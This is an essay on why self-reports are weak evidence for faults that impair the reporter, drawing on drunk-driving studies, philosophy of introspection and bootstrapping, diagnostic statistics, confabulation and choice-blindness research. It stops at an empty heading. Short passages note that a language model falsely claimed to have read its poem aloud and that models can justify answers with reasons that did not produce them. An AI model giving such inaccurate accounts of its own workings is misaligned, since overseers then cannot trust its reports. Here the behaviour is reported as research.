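# The limits of introspection for diagnosing a failure that affects the observer

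## Introspection, self-report and what a diagnosis requires

Doctors, auditors and engineers often start looking for a fault by asking the person, institution or AI system that may have it. The answer is a self-report, a statement the subject makes about its own state. Self-reports are easy to collect and can draw on information that outsiders don't have, but the fault may also affect whatever produces the answer.

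A man who has been drinking at a party means to drive home, and his friends ask whether he is fit to drive. He thinks about it and sincerely says that he is. But he is drunk, and the alcohol that has slowed his reactions has also affected the judgement he used to answer. If he would have given the same answer sober, his friends have learned nothing by asking. The same concern arises for a patient with a brain disease, a company that investigates itself, and a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) whose developers ask it about its own faults.

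In *Effects of alcohol intoxication on driving performance, confidence in driving ability*, Garrisson, Scholey and colleagues (2022) used a driving simulator to test how alcohol affects both people's driving and their confidence in it. Seventeen volunteers each drove 105 kilometres of simulated highway three times, after two doses of vodka and after a placebo of orange juice in a glass with vodka rubbed round the rim. The larger dose produced an average blood alcohol level of 0.07%, and the cars weaved more. The standard deviation of their sideways position was 25.15 cm, against 21.09 cm after the placebo. The drivers' ratings of how well they had driven, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 57.9 after the placebo and 54.6 after the larger dose, a difference that chance could easily explain. The experiment could have missed a modest drop in confidence, because it had few participants and their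 ratings varied widely. Earlier results are mixed. In one study that Garrisson and colleagues cite, drivers at 0.081% to 0.09% recognised that they were driving badly until the experimenters gave them a second task to attend to.

Drinkers also misjudge the alcohol level itself. In *The hazardous (mis)perception of Self-estimated Alcohol intoxication and Fitness to drivE*, Köchling, Geis and colleagues (2021) asked 90 social drinkers to come forward when they thought they had just reached the legal limit of 0.05%. Among those who believed they were at the limit, 39% had already passed it on the first day and 53% on the second. People tended to guess too high on the first day, which is the safe direction, while the average error on the second day was zero. As the evening went on, people increasingly underestimated their level. *Machine learning prediction of blood alcohol concentration* also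 found underestimation outside the laboratory. Across 443,262 readings, 26,646 pocket breathalyser users who guessed before they blew underestimated their level by 0.037 percentage points on average.

### What counts as introspection

Introspection is a way of learning about one's own mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three conditions that few philosophers would drop. The process must yield judgements about the mind, not the outside world. It must concern only one's own mind, so a method that worked equally well on other people would not qualify. And it must concern what is going on now or was going on a moment ago. Many philosophers would add that the judgement must be fairly direct, that it must detect a state that already existed, or that it must take some special effort, but each of these additions has serious opponents.

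The drunk driver can answer his friends in several ways, most of which fall outside this definition. If he attends to whether he feels dizzy, he is introspecting. If he recalls that he had five beers, he is using memory, and if he notices that he needed three tries to get his arm into his coat, he is inferring his state from his behaviour. A friend who had watched him could know both of those facts. Fitness to drive is not a mental state, so introspection could give him only part of the evidence for it.

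Whatever he then says is a self-report, which need not rest on any of these sources. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's language model Gemini 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. In the last of the six steps it described, the model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. Comșa and Shanahan think the model was most likely imitating the many human accounts of writing in its training data.

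### How introspection might work

One long-standing account holds that introspection resembles perception. Locke wrote of an "internal Sense", Kant of an "inner sense", and the twentieth-century philosopher David Armstrong of a "self-scanning process in the brain". Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed a simple mechanism. If wanting something means having a representation of it in a store of desires, a monitor can copy the representation, put "I desire that" in front of it, and add the result to the person's beliefs. On this account, the monitor and the state it monitors are separate but causally linked, so a stroke could in principle cut the link and leave the state intact. Sydney Shoemaker rejected the account for this reason. It implies that a rational person could lack all introspective access to his beliefs, as a blind person lacks sight. Shoemaker argued that such a person would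 end up asserting things like "it's raining but I don't believe that it's raining", which no rational person does. Nichols and Stich cite schizophrenia as a real case of the breakdown because, on their reading, patients monitor their own minds badly even though they reason well about minds in general.

On a rival account, people know their own minds much as they know other people's, by applying a rough theory of psychology to the evidence. Someone might learn that he likes Thai food by noticing that he often crosses town to eat it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik supports this view with evidence that children become able to report their own past false beliefs at about the age when they can attribute false beliefs to others. She suggests that self-knowledge feels immediate only because people are so practised at this theorising, just as a chess master seems simply to see that a move is strong.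 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reached a similar view about the causes of behaviour, from experiments in which people's explanations of their own choices resembled onlookers' guesses. None of them extends the account to all self-knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson, for example, still thought that people know their current sensations with "near certainty". To the extent that the account is right, the driver's answer is only as good as his evidence and reasoning, and a sober friend who has watched him all evening may have better evidence and reason better.

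On the remaining account, people find out what they believe by considering the world. Gareth Evans observed that someone who is asked whether he thinks there will be a third world war considers the state of the world and pays no attention to his own mind. Philosophers call this transparency, and Alex Byrne states it as the rule "if p, believe that you believe that p". The rule gives the correct answer about what you believe even when p is false, because anyone who applies it has already judged that p. This is a problem for diagnosis, because the report can be accurate when the belief is wrong. A drunk driver who asks himself whether he is fit to drive uses his drunken judgement to decide that he is, then accurately reports that he believes so, without detecting the error in the belief.

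These accounts can each be true of different states. Eric Schwitzgebel denies that introspection is a single faculty and thinks that people use whatever mental resources suit the occasion. If he is right, introspection has no single level of reliability.

### What a diagnosis needs

For the friends, the mechanism matters less than whether the answer depends on the fault, because a report helps diagnose a fault only if the fault would change the report. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* sets out two quantities that medical researchers use to measure this. Sensitivity is the share of real faults that a test reports, and specificity is the share of sound cases that it reports as sound.

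Suppose 100 people are leaving the party with car keys, 40 unfit to drive and 60 fit, and somebody asks each of them whether they are fit to drive. The table gives invented figures for three kinds of crowd.

| Crowd | Unfit drivers who admit it | Fit drivers who say they are fit | Sensitivity | Specificity | Unfit drivers among all who say they are fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some insight | 10 of 40 | 54 of 60 | 25% | 90% | 30 of 84 (36%) |
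| No insight | 4 of 40 | 54 of 60 | 10% | 90% | 36 of 90 (40%) |
| Drink raises confidence | 2 of 40 | 54 of 60 | 5% | 90% | 38 of 92 (41%) |

Before drivers are asked, the chance that any one of them is unfit is 40%. In the crowd with some insight, an all-clear (a self-report that nothing is wrong) lowers that chance only to 36%. An admission is more informative, since ten of the sixteen people who say they are unfit are right. In the crowd with no insight, an all-clear leaves the chance at 40%. The positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by one minus specificity, is 0.10/0.10 = 1 for this crowd, and *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* calls a test with that ratio "useless". Where drink makes people surer of themselves, the ratio falls below 1 and an all-clear becomes weak evidence that the driver is unfit.

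Most all-clears can be true even when self-reports have poor sensitivity. If only four drivers in a hundred were unfit, about 97% of the all-clears from the crowd with some insight would be true, but anyone who relied on those reports would still miss three in four unfit drivers. A driver who says he is unfit whenever he feels the least doubt will raise the sensitivity of his reports and lower their specificity without knowing himself any better. *Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023) recommends measures that separate such biases from the capacity to introspect.

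When an observer uses introspection to look for a fault in itself, the fault can change the sensitivity of the test. Statisticians generally treat sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test. That is reasonable for a blood test, because the patient's illness does not affect the laboratory.

### Institutions and language models

Whether institutions or language models have minds is disputed, so the term "introspection" can apply to them only if we loosen the condition that it concerns the mind. In *What forms could introspective systems take?*, Kammerer and Frankish (2023) define introspection broadly, as any process by which a cognitive system represents its own current mental states, provided that the system can use the information to control what it is doing. They intend the definition to cover animals, artificial intelligences and even aliens. Stoljar, in *How Not to Identify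 a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, objects that it is too general. This generality is a particular problem for diagnosis because the definition includes inference from one's own behaviour, which an outsider could carry out just as well.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) hold that introspection requires privileged access to one's own states. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. The man correctly says that he has a fever, but anyone in the room could have learned this from the thermometer. They define introspection in an AI system as learning about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. It is unsettled whether present models do this, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)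 calls the results "mixed".

A diagnosis does not require introspection in the full sense. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) describe a rule that prints a warning whenever the activity inside a model passes a threshold. They would not call this self-monitoring in the strong sense, since nothing in the rule represents the model's state as its own. The rule could still have high sensitivity and be useful to an engineer.

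An institution introspects only by analogy. It has records, instruments and staff who know things that outsiders do not, and an internal audit uses these to report on the institution's present condition. Unlike the driver's dizziness, which only he can feel, this information stays private only until the institution shares it, as when a company opens its files to an outsider.

### How a self-report can miss a fault

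Sometimes the observer has no access to the cause. In a study by Garrisson and colleagues, volunteers took a median of 423 milliseconds to press the right button in a reaction test after the larger dose of vodka, compared with 396.5 before drinking. A slowing of about 26 milliseconds is presumably too small for anybody to feel, drunk or sober. A driver could miss it even with his powers of observation intact, and a breathalyser would give him the information he lacks.

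In other cases the fault damages the monitor, the part of a system that checks how the rest is working. Noticing that a car is drifting takes attention, and alcohol reduces attention. The drivers who stopped recognising their bad driving when they had a second task are an example, since the drifting was as visible as before but they had less attention left to notice it. Extra information, such as a breathalyser reading, may not help such a driver much, because he has to interpret it with the same weakened judgement.

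A person whose self-monitoring works can also judge what he observes by the wrong standard. On the rating scale in the simulator study, the midpoint meant "I drove normally". A man who has driven home after four drinks every Friday for ten years may observe his driving accurately and rate it as normal because it is normal for him. He needs a fixed reference from outside his own history, such as a measurement of how he drives sober. Alcohol can cause all three failures in the same person on the same night, and what he tells his friends would not reveal which had occurred.

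Insincere reports are a different problem. A driver who knows he is drunk but says he is fine has diagnosed himself correctly and is misleading his friends because he wants the car. An incentive may change his answer, such as an offer to pay for a taxi, but a driver who sincerely believes he is fit has no reason to change his. It is hard to tell the two drivers apart from their answers alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that psychologists face the same difficulty when they compare what people say about race with indirect measures of their attitudes, because a person who denies a prejudice may be unaware of it or may want to hide it.

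## The argument that an observer cannot step outside its own condition

The drunk driver has to use his own judgement to find out whether his judgement is sound, and it is tempting to conclude that nobody can diagnose a fault of this kind in himself. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. An observer's own processes produce every self-report it makes.
2. The fault affects those processes.
3. Nobody can trust a report from affected processes to show the fault.
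4. Therefore the observer cannot diagnose the fault.

People who accept this argument often confuse three conclusions. The first is that detection is impossible, so no observer with the fault ever finds it. The second is that detection is unreliable, so some observers with the fault find it but many miss it. The third is that an observer cannot certify its own reliability from inside, because however good it is at finding faults, it cannot show this without relying on the processes in question.

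One drunk who correctly says he is unfit to drive is enough to refute the claim that people cannot detect their own impairment, though their detection may still be unreliable. Sober people also have the problem of certifying their own judgement, since even a driver with excellent judgement can only assess it by using it. That problem therefore can't explain what is wrong with the drunk's answer in particular.

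### Testing the premises

An observer's self-reports can draw on outside evidence, even though its own processes produce them. A driver who reads 0.09% on a breathalyser relies on his own eyes and memory of the legal limit, but he doesn't have to judge his own driving. He may still talk himself out of the result, but alcohol can impair his judgement of his driving long before it stops him reading a number.

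The premise that the fault affects "those processes" is unclear about how many of them it reaches. A fault that disabled all of them would usually leave nobody to give an all-clear, since a man in a coma doesn't say that he is fine. Many faults spare some processes, and the spared ones may pick up the trouble. The drivers who recognised that they were driving badly, until the experimenters gave them a second task, still had enough attention to notice. Even dreaming, which philosophers often treat as the standard example of a state that hides itself, has exceptions. Some people have lucid dreams, in which they know that they are dreaming. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming* mentions lucid dreamers who took part in research on whether people can feel pain in dreams. (They can, though rarely.)

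The premise about trust overlooks the possibility that a fault can affect a process without making it hide the fault. Someone whose arithmetic has gone wrong may add up a column twice and get two different totals, which exposes the fault even though his arithmetic was faulty both times. The philosopher Keith DeRose, quoted in Barnett's *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2013), made the same point about faculties in general, saying that a person could learn that a faculty is unreliable by using it. The premise also overlooks admissions of impairment, which can be right even when drink has affected the judgement behind them.

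To show that detection is impossible, the argument would need two stronger premises: that the fault affects every process that could reveal it, and that it always pushes the report towards an all-clear. Some faults may meet both conditions, but doctors or engineers would have to investigate the particular fault to find out, because no general fact about observers settles it. To show that detection is unreliable, the argument needs only the premise that the fault lowers the report's sensitivity, which researchers can measure by comparing reports with an outside test.

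### The asymmetry reply

Even if no one who has a fault can detect it, people without it may still be able to tell that they are sound. Philosophers developed this point in a long debate about dreams. In his *Meditations*, René Descartes reflects that he seems to be sitting by the fire but has been just as convinced of this in dreams. He finds no certain sign that separates waking from sleeping, so he concludes for the moment that he can't be sure he is awake.

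The English philosopher Bernard Williams offered a reply in 1978, which Marušić (2016) examines in *Asymmetry arguments*. Even if a dreamer can't tell dreaming from waking, it doesn't follow that someone who is awake can't. Stone (1984), in *Dreaming and Certainty*, thinks that every appeal to dreaming as a ground for scepticism rests on the same fallacy, the step from "I can believe that I am wide awake when I am asleep" to "I cannot know that I am wide awake when I am".

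Leite (2009), in *Austin, Dreams, and Skepticism*, illustrates the general pattern with a drunk man who is slurring his words but may be completely convinced that he isn't. A sober man can hear that his own speech is clear. The drunk is in no state to register how he sounds, but the sober man is, so the drunk's mistake is no reason to think that the sober man is guessing.

Stone explains how this can happen by calling wakefulness a "self-recognizing" state. Being wide awake means being alert, attentive and clear-headed, and a person needs these same abilities to recognise the evidence that he is awake. Someone who loses them may therefore be unable to notice the loss. Stone doesn't think every good condition works this way. He observes that beginning philosophy students sometimes show considerable intelligence without realising it, because they can't yet tell an intelligent comment from a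 foolish one.

A driver seems able to judge only part of his fitness to drive by introspection. If he is sober, he may well recognise that he is alert, but he presumably can't feel how quick his reactions are, so his feelings are no better a guide to his reaction speed than a drunk driver's are to theirs.

Sosa (2005), in *Sueños y filosofía*, defends a more radical asymmetry. He argues that dreaming is imagining, not hallucinating. On this view, a man who dreams that he is sitting by the fire does not believe it, just as someone absorbed in a novel does not believe that he is on a whaling ship. Dreams would then never make anyone falsely believe that he is awake, and anyone who really believed that he was awake would be right.

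But a person can use this argument only if he knows that he is believing and not imagining. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Jonathan Ichikawa, who grants that dreams are imaginings but points out that they can still feel just like waking experience. He thinks it would be irresponsible to conclude that one is awake merely because dreams contain no beliefs. Sosa's reply would also be of little use to a drunk man at the party who thinks he can drive, because he believes it enough to get into the car.

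Marušić concludes that asymmetry arguments answer the doubt about dreaming but fail against the doubt that one is a brain in a vat. In that story, a scientist keeps a brain alive and a computer feeds it false experiences. *Scepticism and Possibilities* explains that the victim couldn't detect the deception because the computer provides a perfect illusion of a whole world, which fits everything else the victim experiences.

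Stone's account suggests why a person might be able to tell that he is awake but not that he isn't a brain in a vat. Being awake depends on how his mind is working, and a mind that is working well can register this. But whether his experiences come from real objects depends on causes outside his mind, and the experiences could be the same whatever caused them. A brain in a vat can be as alert and careful as anybody else, so an ordinary person's alertness doesn't show that he isn't one. Leite is more hopeful, and thinks that his defence of ordinary confidence against the dream argument also works against several other sceptical arguments.

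The same distinction applies to more ordinary faults. Suppose a thief forges a company's bank statements before they reach the accounts department. The books will balance even if the accountants are sober, honest and thorough. Accountants at a company with genuine statements also see books that balance. They are right that no money is missing, but unlike the sober man listening to his own voice, they have noticed nothing that the deceived accountants missed, and both departments would have to ask the bank to find out whether their statements are genuine.

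### Not knowing which case one is in

The asymmetry reply shows that a sober driver may know that he is sober. It doesn't give a drunk driver a way to find out that he is drunk. It also doesn't help their friends, who learn nothing from asking if every driver says he is fit to drive.

Each driver also has a problem of his own, because he will conclude that he is sober whether or not he is. Stone imagines a sceptic raising this problem with a man who is wide awake. The sceptic asks how the man knows whether his belief that he has conclusive evidence of being awake is true or false. Stone has the man answer that it is true, and that this is how he knows. The man admits that he can't prove this to the sceptic and asks why that should bother him. This may be enough to answer scepticism, but in a diagnosis the drunk could give the same answer with the same conviction and be wrong.

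Leite offers a way to decide when a person may rely on his own confidence. He draws on the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who held that a bare possibility of error is no reason for doubt, and that a doubt deserves an answer only if there is a specific reason for it. Leite invents the hypothesis that everyone with a brown-haired parent is extremely bad at weighing evidence. Anyone with such a parent who rejects the hypothesis must use the abilities it calls into question. He has no independent grounds for rejecting it, but he is still right to dismiss it because he can see that there is no reason to believe it.

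A person who recognises a specific reason to think himself unreliable about something needs grounds from outside that area before he can rely on his beliefs within it. Leite's example is a man who has reason to think that he made a mistake in a calculation. Even if he made no mistake, he can't argue that the correct answer is 7, that he got 7, and that he was therefore right. He has to check the work again or ask someone else.

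People usually ask for a diagnosis because something has already gone wrong, so the person they ask is seldom free to dismiss the doubt. The driver has had five beers and needed three tries to get his arm into his coat. Under Leite's rule, he can't set those facts aside just because he feels fit. How much he should lower his confidence is a separate question. A pilot who may be short of oxygen faces the same question when he has just calculated how much fuel he needs.

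Later evidence can settle a question about the observer's condition that the observer couldn't answer at the time. *The internal problem of dreaming* (2008) suggests that Descartes's own test for waking, whether an experience fits together with the rest of one's life, can work at least with hindsight. An impaired driver can use the same test the next morning, when he finds his car badly parked, but that is too late for friends who had to decide the night before whether to let him drive.

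### Certifying a source by its own word

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought that trying to prove by reasoning that our reasoning is sound was as absurd as trying to settle doubts about a man's honesty by asking him. In the 1980s, the American philosopher William Alston discussed this problem as epistemic circularity, which means relying on a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable. For example, a person might infer that his eyesight is good from the thousands of times he seemed to see something and it was there, but he relies on his eyesight to know that it was there.

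Alston did not conclude that such arguments are always worthless. If eyesight is in fact reliable, and people may rely on it without first proving that it is, then the items on the list are justified and can support the conclusion. The list still can't settle the matter for someone who seriously doubts his eyesight, because he would doubt every item on it. (Gödel's theorem about consistency proofs is a related but exact result, for formal systems of arithmetic.)

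Jonathan Vogel's fuel gauge example, from 2000, illustrates the circularity. Roxanne has never checked whether her car's gauge works, and she has no other way of knowing how much fuel is in the tank. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She compares the reading with that belief and concludes that the gauge was right. The next day it reads a quarter full, and she reasons in the same way. After ten days the gauge has been "right" ten times out of ten, and Roxanne infers that it is reliable.

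Philosophers call this procedure bootstrapping. Roxanne's gauge happens to be good, but a gauge that gave random readings would have had the same perfect record. Good and broken gauges are equally certain to pass, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.

Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, calls such a procedure a no-lose investigation. Roxanne can work out beforehand that her readings may support the gauge but will never count against it. Titelbaum holds that an investigation that can't undermine a claim can't support it either. He imagines a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests to the court, and to make up convincing ones if he has none. The jester talks all evening, and every story happens to be true. The king still hasn't learned whether the jester is a ladies' man, because he would have heard love stories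 either way.

Barnett thinks Roxanne makes her mistake earlier, on the first day, when she believes the gauge without any reason to think it reliable. In his view, using its readings to judge the gauge itself adds no special error. If he is right, a drunk man's friends should be as wary of his opinion on whether the road is icy, or on anything else that takes the same judgement, as they are of his opinion on whether he is drunk.

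An outright ban on bootstrapping would count against a wide range of theories. Vogel aimed his example at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, but Stewart Cohen argued that the problem arises for any theory on which a source can justify a belief before the believer has reason to think the source reliable. *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* gives the example of a person who "tests" his colour vision with a pack of coloured cards. When a card looks red, he concludes that it is red, and therefore that it is the way it looks, and he repeats this reasoning through the pack.

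One remedy is a principle that *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* takes from Cohen: a source can give a person knowledge only if he knows that it is reliable. But then he needs to know that his eyes and memory are reliable before he can learn anything from them, and it is hard to see how he could find that out. James Van Cleve has argued that any theory that rules out bootstrapping will be open to scepticism. Barnett suggests holding gauges and witnesses to a stricter standard than one's own faculties. A person would need a prior reason to trust a gauge but not to rely on his perception and reasoning, so he could use them to check themselves. That may answer the sceptic, but a driver who has had five beers has a specific reason to doubt his judgement, and on Leite's view he would still need independent grounds.

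Roxanne never asks the gauge whether it is reliable. Barnett shows that when somebody does ask a source this, a yes can be some evidence that it is reliable, because the answer could have been no. For example, suppose there is an equal chance that a source is always right and that it is right only half the time. When asked whether it is always right, a perfect source says yes, while the other kind says yes half the time. A yes therefore raises the chance that the source is perfect from one half to two thirds.

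Barnett then adds the possibility that the source is always wrong, as Descartes feared his own reason might be if a demon had designed it. Suppose all three possibilities are equally likely at the start.

| How often the source is right | Chance before asking | Chance that it answers yes | Chance after a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 33% | 100% | 40% |
| Half the time | 33% | 50% | 20% |
| Never | 33% | 100% | 40% |

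If a source says it is reliable, that is evidence against its being mediocre, but it fits a perfect source and a perfectly misleading one equally well. On average, the source is still as likely to be wrong as right. The value of an all-clear therefore depends on the suspected fault. A fault that makes answers erratic will sometimes produce an admission, so an all-clear is some evidence against it. But an all-clear does not help distinguish a perfectly healthy source from one with a fault that always produces an all-clear.

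### Repairing a ship at sea

The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea. They can replace any plank, as long as they stand on other planks while they do it. On this view, people cannot step entirely outside their own condition, but they may not need to. A person who doubts his memory can check it against his diary, and if he doubts that he wrote the diary, he can check the handwriting.

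Some philosophers defend circular support of this kind. DeRose argued, in defence of Descartes, that finding that a faculty supports itself would have some value, because it could have turned out to undermine itself. Barnett replies that this evidence is often too weak to justify belief, and is worthless if the faculty misleads systematically. Leite points out that two beliefs can depend on each other without harm, so long as neither has to be established first. That condition fails once there is a specific reason to doubt one of them, because the doubtful belief then needs to be supported from elsewhere first.

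Some circular checks are therefore better than others, and a person can choose the better ones. The driver who asks himself whether he feels fit relies on his judgement alone. If he tries to walk along a line, he uses his eyes to check his legs, and he may well stagger. A stagger would tell him something even though the drink has affected his eyes too. Walking straight would tell him less, and how much less depends on how many people in his state can do it. Alcohol affects eyes, legs and judgement together, so their agreement is weaker evidence that he is fit than it would be if each could fail only separately. Like Neurath's sailors, who must stand on sound planks to replace a rotten one, he needs some faculties that still work to detect the failure of others.

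Roxanne could more simply put a dipstick in the tank. Titelbaum notes that philosophers recommend independent checks like this one but say very little about what makes a check independent. The dipstick is independent of the gauge because the faults that would make the gauge misread don't change how far up the stick the fuel comes. A second gauge wired to the same float would not be independent, because a stuck float could give both gauges the same wrong reading.

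## Reports about causes that were never observed

People usually know what they have just done, but they may never have observed what made them do it. Most can still give a reason when asked. Missing access means that the process behind the behaviour was never open to introspection, so the person has to build the report from a theory of what usually causes such behaviour. A driver who stops late may say that the road was wet. He can't feel that vodka has slowed his reactions, but he knows that cars take longer to stop on wet roads. He may be right, but he would probably have given the same explanation if the vodka had been to blame.

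Missing access can affect healthy, sober people, unlike anosognosia, in which brain damage or disease leaves a patient unaware of a deficit.

### Explanations built from theories

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence that people often explain their own judgements and choices by citing causes they never observed. In one study, interviewers in a shop showed 52 people four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, almost everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that people look along the row before choosing and so favour what they see last.

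People also reported influences that had no effect. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one rating. Other students read a passage from a novel about a drunken mother whose baby drowns. A description of the baby's messy crib did not measurably increase the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read the description said it had. As a test for what had influenced them, these people's reports had poor sensitivity and poor specificity.

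Nisbett and Wilson thought that people judge whether a cause is plausible and mistake that judgement for introspection. If so, onlookers who share the same theories should give the same answers without having had the experience. Nisbett and his colleague Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file on an applicant to be a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five factors, including whether the file described the applicant as attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant and then estimated how much each factor had affected their judgements. Onlookers saw only brief descriptions of the factors and predicted how each would affect a judgement. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

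| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and onlookers' predictions | Readers' reports and the actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| How likeable she was | 0.89 | −0.31 |

Readers were very accurate about what had affected their judgements of intelligence, but onlookers were just as accurate (0.98). Most people know that good academic results make someone seem intelligent. For the other three judgements, both groups relied on similar theories and were similarly wrong. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report shouldn't count as awareness of a cause unless it is more accurate than an onlooker's prediction. Song and Lederman's definition of introspection in AI systems includes a similar requirement.

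A person who diagnoses himself from a theory of usual causes tends to be right about common faults and wrong about unusual ones. Someone who has become irritable may blame a busy month at work, a common cause of irritability, and never think of an overactive thyroid. Friends who share his theory may agree with him, but their agreement adds little evidence. Even Nisbett and Wilson, who are psychologists, predicted causes poorly. They tried to choose influences that people would be wrong about, but most of those they expected to matter had no effect, and many they expected not to matter did. They learned this by comparing groups that differed only in whether they had been exposed to the influence.

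### What the experiments leave open

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some shoppers may have suspected that position had influenced them and denied it to avoid looking foolish. They also accepted that people may often have been right to say that something else had mattered more.

The table is also limited because each correlation compares averages for only five influences. It can't show whether a reader who was put off more than most by the spilled coffee knew this about herself. Other psychologists reanalysed the experiment, objected that its statistical tests were inappropriate, and concluded that the readers did have some access to what had influenced them. Wilson conceded in 2002 that the claims of 1977 had gone too far.

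The philosophical paper *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its causes, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. Suppose a shopper chose the last pair of stockings because it felt softest. She may have described her decision accurately, even though the pair's position made it feel that way. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help much with diagnosis. If she buys stock for a shop and keeps choosing the last sample on the table, she needs to know about the position effect, and she won't learn about it from an accurate account of how each sample felt.

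The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that the accuracy of a report depends on when and how the experimenter asks for it. On their account, people can accurately report information while they are attending to it. Someone who thinks aloud while doing a sum in his head can give good evidence of the steps he takes. If the experimenter asks him afterwards why he did it that way, he may have to reconstruct the answer, and the question may be about something he never attended to. In a later comparison of methods, people who described their thinking afterwards forgot or made up a substantial amount in every task.

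Nisbett and Wilson said they had not ruled out accurate reports of such processes. They allowed that an experimenter might get better reports by interrupting people mid-decision or coaching them in introspection. But thinking aloud would probably not have exposed the position effect in the shop, because if the shoppers never thought about position, even a complete record of their thoughts would have left it out.

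### When the experimenter knows the cause

The stocking study showed that position had influenced the shoppers as a group, but it couldn't identify which ones. Research on split-brain patients avoids this problem because the experimenter knows what started a particular action. Surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat severe epilepsy. The left half usually controls speech, and an experimenter can show a picture to one half alone by flashing it on one side of the patient's field of view.

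In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left hemisphere of a patient known as P.S. and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. They then asked him to choose related pictures from a set in front of him. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. When they asked him why, he answered using his left hemisphere, which had seen the shovel but not the snow. He explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

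Psychologists call this confabulation, a sincere but made-up explanation of one's own behaviour or state. P.S. knew about his operation and could have said he had no idea why his left hand chose the shovel, but the made-up reason apparently satisfied him. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes up explanations for whatever the person does. Split-brain patients are few and their brains are unusual, so their explanations can't show how often healthy people confabulate. Language models can also justify an answer with reasons that did not produce it.

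### Choice blindness

Experimenters can use a card trick to look for confabulation in healthy people. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked for the reasons. On three trials, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph instead.

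Participants noticed the switch at once on 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Counting people who said afterwards that they had noticed raised the total to at most 26%. People missed switches between faces that looked quite different about as often as switches between similar ones. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness. When asked afterwards, 84% of people said they would notice such a switch if someone tried it on them.

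People explained the switched photographs as confidently, in as much detail and with as much emotion as the ones they had really chosen, according to raters who didn't know which explanations were which. Some participants praised a feature that only the substituted face had, which can't have been the reason for their choice. Others mentioned a feature of the face they had originally chosen, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a woman who wasn't smiling. They still remembered part of their original reason but didn't realise that the picture had changed.

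*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports a similar experiment with jam and tea. People tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose one. The experimenters then secretly switched the contents of the containers, and people sampled what they thought was their choice again while explaining why they preferred it. They noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the alternatives were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

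But people can notice a switch and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this in two computer experiments with 64 participants. In the first, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and the computer then showed them the wrong picture on eight trials. They reported 56% of the switches straight away. After the experimenters explained the trick, participants identified most of the rest, which raised the total to 92%. Their pupils, which widen when people are surprised, had also widened on the switches they let pass. Ten people had reported nothing during the experiment, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it.

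The results for black-and-white faces were less clear. The other 23 participants reported 60% of these switches at once and 72% in all, but more than a third of the trials they picked out afterwards had not involved a switch. The computer experiments also do not settle what happened in the original study, because they showed people the picture for five seconds before asking for an explanation and used no sleight of hand. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the original study had confirmed that the effect was real and that people had not simply been afraid to speak up.

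The detection rate also depends on the setting. People report more switches when the experimenter seems incompetent, according to *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, presumably because they can then blame someone else for the mistake. Sauerland (2014), in *This is the person you selected*, found that when people had judged faces by preference, they missed only 27% of switches at the time. When they had to recognise a face and the switch came 48 hours later, they missed 68%.

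The 13% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often people fail to notice that they were given something they didn't choose. The evidence about their explanations is stronger. Eight of the ten silent participants in the first computer experiment said they had given reasons for choosing pictures that they knew, or at least suspected, they hadn't chosen. A person can give a fluent, detailed reason for a choice he never made, whether he is confabulating or just playing along, so a listener can't take fluency or detail as a sign that he has observed the cause.

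### Can a better interview help?

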